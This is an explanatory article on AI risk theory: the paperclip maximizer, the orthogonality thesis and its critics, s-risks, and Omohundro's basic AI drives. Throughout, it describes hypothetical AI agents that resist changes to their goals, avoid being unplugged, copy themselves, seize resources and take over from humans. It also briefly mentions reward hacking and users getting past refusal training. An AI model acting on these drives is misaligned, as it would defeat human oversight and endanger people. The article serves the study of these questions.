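# Superintelligences with malign or non-expansionist terminal values in fiction and theory

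## Superintelligence, terminal goals and the assumption of indifference

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly imagine one that neither likes nor dislikes people and has a use for everything within reach. A superintelligence could conceivably want people to suffer instead, or it could want very little, stay in one place, or stop after finishing a job. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such agents are possible and how they would behave, and novelists and film-makers have portrayed them for decades.

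In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and Bostrom points out that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. The definition covers only ability, so two superintelligences could have entirely different goals.

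### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

Decision theorists distinguish terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help to achieve other goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give everyday examples in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People want delicious food for its own sake, but they manufacture plastic because it is useful and would give it up if something better came along.

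One example is a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it steps out of the way of a truck because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were destroyed. Fetching the coffee is its terminal goal, and staying intact is an instrumental one.

A utility function makes this precise by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the robot's function gives 1 to any outcome in which the coffee arrives and 0 to any other. The robot can cross a busy road, where a truck will hit it one time in ten, or take a longer route on which it always gets through. Decision theorists compare actions with uncertain results by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Crossing the road scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the longer route scores 1, so the robot takes the longer route, although its utility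 function contains no term for survival. If self-sacrifice were somehow the surest way to deliver the coffee, the robot would sacrifice itself by the same rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it might do so more readily than a human would.

MIRI's *The Problem* uses "goal-oriented behavior" to describe any system that persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. A machine can be said to "want" something in this sense whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on a chessboard. It changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, and nothing an opponent does will make it stop playing to win.

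### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration of a dangerous superintelligence is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in his 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose only terminal goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

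The machine in the story kills people without malice, and its programmers meant well. The machine's utility function counts only paperclips. People die because their bodies, and the air, water and soil that keep them alive, are matter that could become paperclips or factories. Bostrom's later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds that humans might also pose a threat to such a machine, but he was more certain of their value as raw material, writing that "they certainly constitute physical resources."

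Yudkowsky summarized the point in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in a line that writers on AI risk still repeat. He wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. He later made the same point in economic terms, arguing that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost because the paperclip maximizer could have used the atoms. This argument was part of a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted and answered.

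*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the current form of this view. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose the terminal goals of a modern AI system. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs look right, but the developers do not learn what produces those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and so produced people who like sweet tastes. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise develop a strange preference, as remote from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar, and would direct resources towards it. They do not expect such an AI to be malicious, and they do not think it would need malice to do harm. They compare it to people who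 destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, though most people bear orangutans no ill will.

A goal does not have to be as simple as paperclips to be dangerous. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the book's website, reprints a 2023 parable by Soares in which an engineer takes comfort in the thought that a real AI would have complex values. The AI then burns every human for fuel and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, which satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows have no audience, and the AI has no feelings, so it cannot enjoy them either.

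Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference because caring about people in the right way is a narrow target among the things an AI could end up wanting, and they think hasty development will probably miss it. Much the same reasoning counts against malice, because a goal of hurting people also has to refer to people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they consider an AI that absorbs preferences from whatever concepts appear in its training data. They say it would care about hell about as much as heaven, unless something biased it towards the things humans speak of fondly. They treat this case as a side issue because they doubt that AIs will acquire preferences this way. But it shows that indifference is a prediction about how training will turn out and does not follow from the concept of superintelligence.

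Indifference would also be harmless in an agent that had no use for anything people need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers whether an AI might let people live because it has no particular reason to kill them. He answers that the biosphere contains a lot of energy the AI could use. MIRI adds that the AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, and that rapidly growing industry could make the Earth too hot or too polluted for life. In all three cases the AI acts without hatred, but it is pursuing a large-scale goal or guarding it against rivals.

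A further objection is that an indifferent machine might keep people alive as trading partners, since even a strictly superior party can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this gain disappears when overpowering the weaker party yields more than trading with it, and gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon. One reply to Soares's post accepts the general picture but puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%.

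### Attitude to other minds and appetite for resources

The paperclip maximizer has two properties that are easy to run together. It gives no weight to what happens to other minds, and it can always use more matter and energy. Either property could be present without the other, so there are two separate questions to ask of any agent:

- Does it want good, nothing or harm for other minds?
- Does it want unlimited resources, a fixed amount or as little as possible?

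Attitude and appetite can both be described in terms of the agent's utility function. Attitude is whether the function puts positive, zero or negative weight on the welfare of others. Appetite is how the agent's utility changes as its resources grow. Utility can keep rising, level off, or fall because the agent prefers to use less. The table gives a hypothetical agent for each combination.

| | Unlimited resources | A fixed amount | As little as possible |
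|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants good for other minds** | A builder that turns galaxy after galaxy into homes for flourishing civilizations | A guardian that keeps the people of one planet healthy and needs only the equipment for that | An adviser that wants people to thrive and runs on the smallest computer that will hold it |
| **Wants nothing for other minds** | The paperclip maximizer | A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips | A machine that solves one puzzle with the least possible energy and then switches itself off |
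| **Wants harm for other minds** | A tormentor that fills every star system it can reach with suffering minds | A jailer that torments one group of captives and has no use for more | A saboteur that wants one rival's project to fail and spends as little as it can on the job |

Most of the literature on AI risk concerns the middle-left cell. Fiction has given more attention to the bottom row, which includes AM, the computer that tortures the last survivors of humanity in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". The builder at the top left is as expansionist as the paperclip maximizer. An engineer in Soares's parable observes that humans who hoped to fill the universe with happy people would look single-minded to a machine that wanted titanium cubes, since they would never decide that they had enough galaxies and use a spare one for cubes.

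The table assumes that a superintelligence could hold any of these goals, which is roughly what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. It also sorts agents by what they want, which may not match what they do. The machine that wants 32 paperclips comes from a footnote in *The Superintelligent Will*, where Bostrom argues that even this modest goal could lead the machine to acquire resources without limit, because it could keep testing whether it had really made 32. He argues more broadly that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same means, including resources, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. If he is right, many agents whose goals place them in the middle column would behave like those on the left.

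The top row also needs a caution, because an agent can wish people well by its own standards and still produce a future they would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with several examples, none of which they expect to happen. An AI might preserve humans after editing them to suit its own taste. It might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might share every human value except the liking for novelty, and repeat the same best day forever. A positive weight on others' welfare gives them some protection only if the agent's idea of welfare resembles theirs.

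### Outcomes worse and milder than extinction

The other cells matter in practice because superintelligences that do not share human values can produce very different results. LessWrong is a discussion site where much of this theory took shape. Its page *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* describes four possible outcomes of building a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals its makers did not intend. The AI could wipe out humanity and do nothing worse. It could wipe out humanity and then simulate many civilizations of suffering aliens. It could fill the universe with experiences of severe suffering. Or it could keep humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing them immense suffering.

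An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and two of those four outcomes qualify. An indifferent agent could cause them, though the bottom row of the table contains the more obvious causes. An AI might simulate suffering aliens because the simulation helped it predict something, with no interest in how the aliens felt. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) makes the related point that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, although people tend to treat extinction as a single outcome.

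A superintelligence's desire to expand affects how much harm or good it does. A tormentor that wants ever more victims and has the means to colonize space is a far greater danger than a jailer with one group of captives, though the jailer's captives would be no better off than the tormentor's victims. A benevolent superintelligence with little desire to expand would do less good than one with more.

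The Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists largely to prevent these futures, says in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. How much attention they deserve also depends on how bad they would be. If one future is a hundred times as bad as extinction and a fiftieth as likely, it contributes twice as much expected harm. The factor of a hundred is a moral judgement, however, and people who weigh suffering against death differently will choose a different number.

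Milder outcomes could come from agents on the right of the table, which might take what they need and leave the rest of the world alone, or from agents that care slightly about people and have resources to spare. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that uses a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to keep some happy humans in what they call a terrarium. They think this is unlikely and would regard the loss of everything outside the terrarium as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, though the people inside would survive.

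## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

A superintelligence that wants people to suffer is worth worrying about only if such a goal is compatible with great intelligence. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that it is, and named his view the orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and terminal goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any terminal goal could in principle accompany more or less any level of intelligence. Many people assume the opposite about cruel goals, because they expect a mind far wiser than any human to see that cruelty is wrong.

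Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers would call a person irrational if their greatest wish was to count all the blades of grass in the world. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, economists would consider this person rational as long as their aims and actions were consistent. Bostrom's idea of intelligence is close to the economists' idea of rationality, but he also requires an intelligent agent to be very good at getting what it wants.

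The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. An agent must also be able to use its goal to make decisions, which may take some processing power. And an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, add that the agent's environment matters. They distinguish a strong reading of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any given environment, from a weak reading, on which almost any pairing is possible in at least one environment.

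Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an environment in which a paperclip maximizer would give up its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Cases like this count only against the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis.

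The thesis resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth, including truths about right and wrong, without acquiring a new goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Hume and Bostrom with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might also bring moral insight.

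Bostrom also defends the thesis without relying on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a powerful system so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires. According to the blog post, committed believers in objective morality are likely to reject the appeal to overriding desires, since they think moral beliefs would override the desires. The post presents the claim that intelligence need not bring the relevant beliefs as harder to defeat.

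### Possible, buildable and likely

Writers on AI risk make three different claims about superintelligences with strange or terrible goals: that such agents could exist, that people could build them, and that people probably will. Bostrom's thesis is about what could exist. He notes that it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a particular goal, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

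Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* comes closer to a claim about what people could build. It describes a strong form of the thesis, on which creating an agent that pursues a goal need be no harder than pursuing the goal itself. In his example, an alien pays people a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid. The version of the article on the reference site Arbital adds that such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself. The example works just as well if the alien pays for suffering, since people know a great deal about how to cause it.

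Whether anyone will build such an agent depends on what developers want and how well their methods work. LessWrong's page on the orthogonality thesis describes it as a claim about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents", so we can't use it to predict which designs developers will choose.

### Armstrong's argument in three steps

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote a longer defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as becoming much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can have almost any of the remaining goals. He needs no separate argument for lower levels of intelligence, because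 engineers can always make an agent stupider.

He starts with an ideal agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives a reward signal and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the plan with the highest weighted reward. In simplified form, the score of a plan *p* is

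score(*p*) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × R(*p*, *q*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that fits the agent's observations so far, and uses each program's length in bits. R(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that plan *p* would earn if *q* described the real world.

The agent's predictions come from the programs and their weights, and only R specifies its goal. Suppose one such agent earns reward for reducing suffering and another for increasing it. Each can choose among three plans, which would lead to 2, 10 and 500 hours of agony. Given the same observations, both agents would predict these figures equally well, but the first would choose the plan that leads to 2 hours and the second the plan that leads to 500.

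AIXI cannot exist, because no computer could carry out its calculation. To get to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing an ordinary AI that would pursue its goal in the real world. If the design succeeds, an AI with that goal is physically possible, whether or not any human could have designed it. Anyone who denies this for some goal has to accept surprising consequences. A human society that spent a million years and huge resources trying to build such an AI would have to fail. No training or evolution could produce a capable agent with the goal. A rich and determined society that adopted the goal as its own could not achieve it either. That last consequence is plainly false for cruelty, since states have run efficient systems of torture.

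Armstrong next considers AIs about as capable as an average human. Some designs would have a separate utility function, which their builders could replace to change the goal. For other designs, he relies on the variety of human motives. He argues that if a single person has ever had a goal, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with the same goal, if only by making a digital copy of that person's brain. His examples include religious saints, serial killers and the many people who once enjoyed torture and executions as public entertainment. Developers could then push an AI's goals further, for instance by rewarding it for increasingly extreme behaviour.

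An AI's designers could also turn an instrumental goal into a terminal one. Many people would do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building a similar threat into an AI, with a simple program that measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the system if there is none. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of one particular agent, even if that agent is dead. He notes that vengeful humans already behave a little like this.

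Armstrong considers the last step the most open to attack. The process of design or self-improvement that produces a superintelligence might be unable to reach large categories of goals, or it might lead every superintelligence that people built to one of a small set of goals. Armstrong calls the second possibility convergence and thinks it very unlikely, because it would mean that designers with an unusual goal could not stop their creation from drifting away from it, even if they knew about the danger and did all they could to prevent it.

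He supports this with the example of an Oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a human-level AI with an arbitrary goal. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to and takes the one that best serves its goal. The combined system is a superintelligence with that goal. A critic of the thesis would have to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that an Oracle would stop working when its answers served the wrong purpose.

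Armstrong concludes that people could probably build superintelligences with a very wide range of goals, though he does not call his argument a proof. He concedes that some types of goal might be possible in theory but unreachable in practice. Cruel goals are unlikely to be among these, because a machine designed to cause suffering needs the same knowledge as one designed to prevent it. Both have to recognize suffering, predict it and understand its causes. Armstrong leaves aside the problem of defining a goal in terms that a machine can measure. That is a large gap in the argument, but it affects kind goals as much as cruel ones.

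### What the thesis cannot predict

Armstrong's steps work equally well for modest goals. An ideal agent could be rewarded only for solving one puzzle. Plenty of people want a quiet life and little more than they have, so an AI could want the same. An Oracle would answer an unambitious AI's questions as accurately as an ambitious one's. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with every agent in the table of attitudes and appetites, and it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to expand. That prediction needs a separate argument, such as instrumental convergence.

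The thesis also leaves open how probable any goal is. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often move from the modest claim that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence to the bolder claim that knowing an agent's intelligence doesn't help predict its goals. The name encourages this, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one informal poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though a comment may have influenced them. Polls this small show only that some people interpret the thesis as the bolder claim.

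Let P(G) be the probability that an AI has the goal G, and P(G | S) the probability that it has G if it is superintelligent. The bold claim is that P(G | S) = P(G) for every goal. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a superintelligence with the goal G could exist, even if P(G | S) is one in a billion.

People who accept the bold claim sometimes conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, because few goals are compatible with it. This would follow if developers drew goals at random from an enormous space. But Armstrong expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, which will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. The forum post adds that nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and that this could make up for a good deal of technical difficulty.

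Competition could also favour some goals over others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange goals are possible but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals depend on greater intelligence and more options would have an advantage. It does not conclude that the winners would be compatible with humans. The chance of a cruel superintelligence therefore depends much more on how people build AIs and what happens to them afterwards than on how many goals are possible.

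### Whether a superintelligence would think better of its goal

Several philosophers have argued that intelligence brings good goals with it, or at least tends to. We can test their arguments on a superintelligence that fully understands suffering and wants more of it. We can call it the tormentor, like the agent in the table, although the number of its victims does not matter here. An argument might show that the tormentor is impossible, that it is possible but irrational, or only that it is unlikely.

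Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on its own terms but deny that it supports the fear of human extinction. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

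Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A purely instrumental intelligence might resemble AlphaGo, the superhuman Go program. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as bribes and power supplies. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is. A machine with the general's breadth of view could also ask whether winning at Go was worth the trouble. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could realize that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but could never realize that some things matter more than winning.

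Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider that idea and still reject it. Greater intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones, so it makes the agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. An agent that is thinking about changing its terminal goal needs a standard for comparing the alternatives, and the standard it has at that moment is its current goal. The paperclip maximizer therefore normally resists a change of goal.

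Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a machine could not have according to the usual argument. One is that stabbing a person hurts them and is therefore something to avoid, other things being equal. A superintelligence that wanted to torment people would agree that stabbing hurts, but would count that as a reason to stab. Learning more about pain would not lead it to conclude that stabbing is something to avoid, unless it already wanted to prevent pain or facts about right and wrong could motivate it by themselves.

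Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This makes it plausible that some AIs will do the same, but it does not show that every AI must, or that reflection always leads away from cruelty, so the tormentor remains possible. Häggström's position also has a weakness, which he admits. He assumes that an agent can have a stable terminal goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

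### Learning a terminal goal

Häggström's reply works only if the agent has a definite goal to judge by. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that an agent with a complicated goal would start out with a definite one. Even "maximize paperclips" is vague. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap when used. They could not settle every question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

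But learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was already its real terminal goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and tries to escape it by appealing to coherence. An agent can adjust its beliefs, aims and plans until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. Coherence gives the agent a reason to prefer one version of its goal to another, but is too abstract to be a goal itself.

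The rest of his argument leads from coherence to ethics. Petersen begins with Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined the life of such a person, whom she called Hortense. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

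Software can copy and divide itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor that carried on its aims. By the same reasoning, Petersen argues, it would see itself as a successor to its human designers and take their aims into account when working out its own. The designers' aims aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the AI would look for a way to make everyone's goals fit together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

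Petersen exempts goals simple enough to program directly, and says that people would still be in serious trouble if a superintelligence had one. That exemption probably does not cover the tormentor, because nobody has a definition of suffering that a programmer could write down. The tormentor would have to learn the details of its goal, but it could decide whether boredom counts as suffering without deferring to its victims' wishes. To make people suffer, it would need to know what they want and what they dread, and it could learn both without adopting their preferences.

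The tormentor would not have Hortense's trouble either, because it wants the same thing every day. Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's own successors to everyone else, since the tormentor's victims, unlike its copies, do not share its aims. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Emperor Caligula who aims to maximize suffering. Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that an agent with a consistent policy for acting is already ethical.

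Parfit would call some preferences irrational, however consistently an agent pursued them. Bostrom answers that such an agent might be partly insensitive to objective reasons but superb at planning. If so, a superintelligent tormentor could be irrational in Parfit's sense and just as dangerous as a rational one. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. The remaining 70% includes indifferent and modest agents as well as cruel ones, so it is not the chance of a tormentor.

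### Moral facts and motivation

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true. If they are right, there may be a standard for judging goals that does not depend on the goals an agent already has. Häggström points out that realism alone would not be enough to reform a superintelligence. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers use the term internalism for the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates the agent making it. Häggström calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

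If the Tall Order is true and cruelty is objectively wrong, a superintelligence could not remain a tormentor once it understood what it was doing. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could end up almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but would end up at the one morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There could also be an intermediate number of end points, and designers would then have to make sure that an AI started out near a good one.

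Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism the figure was 41%, and for its denial 45%. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Philosophers' opinions are also at best a rough guide to whether the views are true.

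Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and allow that other motives can outweigh it. A superintelligence might be neither normal nor rational in this sense. Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not rule out a malign superintelligence. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory as well as a professor of ethics does but have no desire to act on it. Strong internalists usually accept that people could talk and reason in this way, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would motivate them. The tormentor could then write an excellent paper on why torture is wrong and still torture people, even if internalists are right that it has not sincerely judged torture to be wrong.

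A realist might answer that internalism is also a claim about how minds work, and that nobody can fully understand suffering without seeing that it is bad and wanting it to stop. The tormentor would then be impossible. But the realist's answer does not rule out an agent that lacks only this understanding and knows everything else about suffering, including how to predict and cause it. That agent would do the same harm. Bostrom similarly allows that grasping moral facts might require a faculty that an agent could lack while being excellent at instrumental reasoning.

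The Tall Order would also not guarantee that people survived. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals and letting almost all the rest be converted.

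Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the danger without removing it. The blog post comes to a similar conclusion and recommends acting as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophical question is unsettled and a mistake could be disastrous.

### Whether moral learning comes with general intelligence

People often seem to become morally better as they learn more, whether or not moral facts in themselves motivate them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis can no longer regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. That doesn't necessarily follow, because education might improve people by developing a concern for others that nearly all of them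 already have, and an AI might start without that concern.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores reasons for thinking that there is a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to the ethical features of a situation. Infants form expectations about people and revise those expectations when they turn out wrong, much as they learn about objects. By nine months they can tell from behaviour what someone is trying to do. By three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they believe it is unfair or causes harm. If moral sensitivity grows out of general learning, developers might not be able to remove it from an AI without damaging its other abilities.

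Railton finds support in research on psychopathy. Researchers have found that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control, and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others, contrary to the popular image of them as brilliant and controlled. Railton acknowledges that people with manipulative, "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community is easier than building one, and that cooperative communities are better at acquiring knowledge. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to handle new situations better than cars that each used their data for their own advantage.

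Railton's argument is about what is likely to develop by default. As Dung notes, Railton does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral, so the argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Dung adds that skill at moral reasoning is different from wanting to be moral, and that an agent whose only terminal goal is to make paperclips has no reason to act on its moral conclusions.

Railton's own description of machine empathy shows how a machine could have intelligence without concern for others. A machine without feelings could model what people feel and want, and could then give their goals weight of their own when it compared its options. The modelling requires intelligence, but the weight is part of the machine's utility function, and a designer or a training process could make it positive, zero or negative. A tormentor would model people very well and give their goals negative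 weight.

Existing AI systems provide some evidence for this separation. Developers train most advanced systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a score. Dung points out that the method can produce great skill at raising almost any score, however pointless, as long as rewards are not too rare. Systems that play video games have found ways to collect points without playing as their designers intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether training on just any score could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If it could not, the need for broad abilities would restrict the goals a superintelligence could have.

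Railton's evidence comes from human development, and machines may develop differently. To the extent that it carries over, it makes the tormentor less likely, particularly if superintelligence arises in a community of AIs that have to trust one another. It would apply less to a single system that could learn what it needed without anyone's trust.

### Whether intelligence needs values to work at all

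In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel objects that the orthogonality thesis misdescribes intelligence. He calls the separation of intelligence from values convenient for mathematics but "highly unrealistic" in practice. In living things the two evolved together, because both serve survival. Animals' vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. The bitter taste of a berry is both a prediction that it may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out.

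Heylighen argues that any intelligence needs values of this kind to decide what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could examine them all. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Heylighen thinks no agent that tried to judge everything by a single utility function could overcome it.

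Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem by producing text that would plausibly come next. They learn what is plausible from human writing, and they learn human values along with it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". Heylighen says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximized paperclip production would suggest using human flesh.

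Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent has to know what to ignore. But chess programs beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. They search a small number and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, so a program's preference for well-protected kings would count as a value, but it has nothing to do with concern for people. The frame problem shows that intelligence needs some preferences about what matters, and those preferences could serve a cruel goal. A superintelligence that wanted to torment people would notice fear and pain at once and ignore whatever had no bearing on them. It wouldn't have to find the best possible plan, only one good enough to defeat human resistance.

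Heylighen's case is stronger for language models, which learn from human writing. But he also explains that developers have to train them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes, and that users may still be able to get around this training. If the ability to cause harm came with an unwillingness to cause it, developers would not need to teach refusal separately. He also notes that a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values, because it has learned from people who disagreed. A model trained on texts that contain plenty of cruelty as well as condemnation of it may be kind by default, which would make a tormentor less likely to emerge from it, but it also learns how cruel people think and what they want.

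## Why most goals seem to call for resources, and how strong the argument is

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro set out the main argument for expecting a superintelligence to expand, which Bostrom later refined. Omohundro wanted to show that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, it will try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

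Omohundro starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Such a system has a reason to improve its own software, because it will benefit from an improvement for the rest of its existence. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a change to the goal would last just as long. It has a reason to remove inconsistencies that waste its resources, too. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. The chess robot will protect itself, just as the coffee-fetching robot avoids trucks, because it can't achieve its goal if it is destroyed. The system will also seek space, time, matter and usable energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

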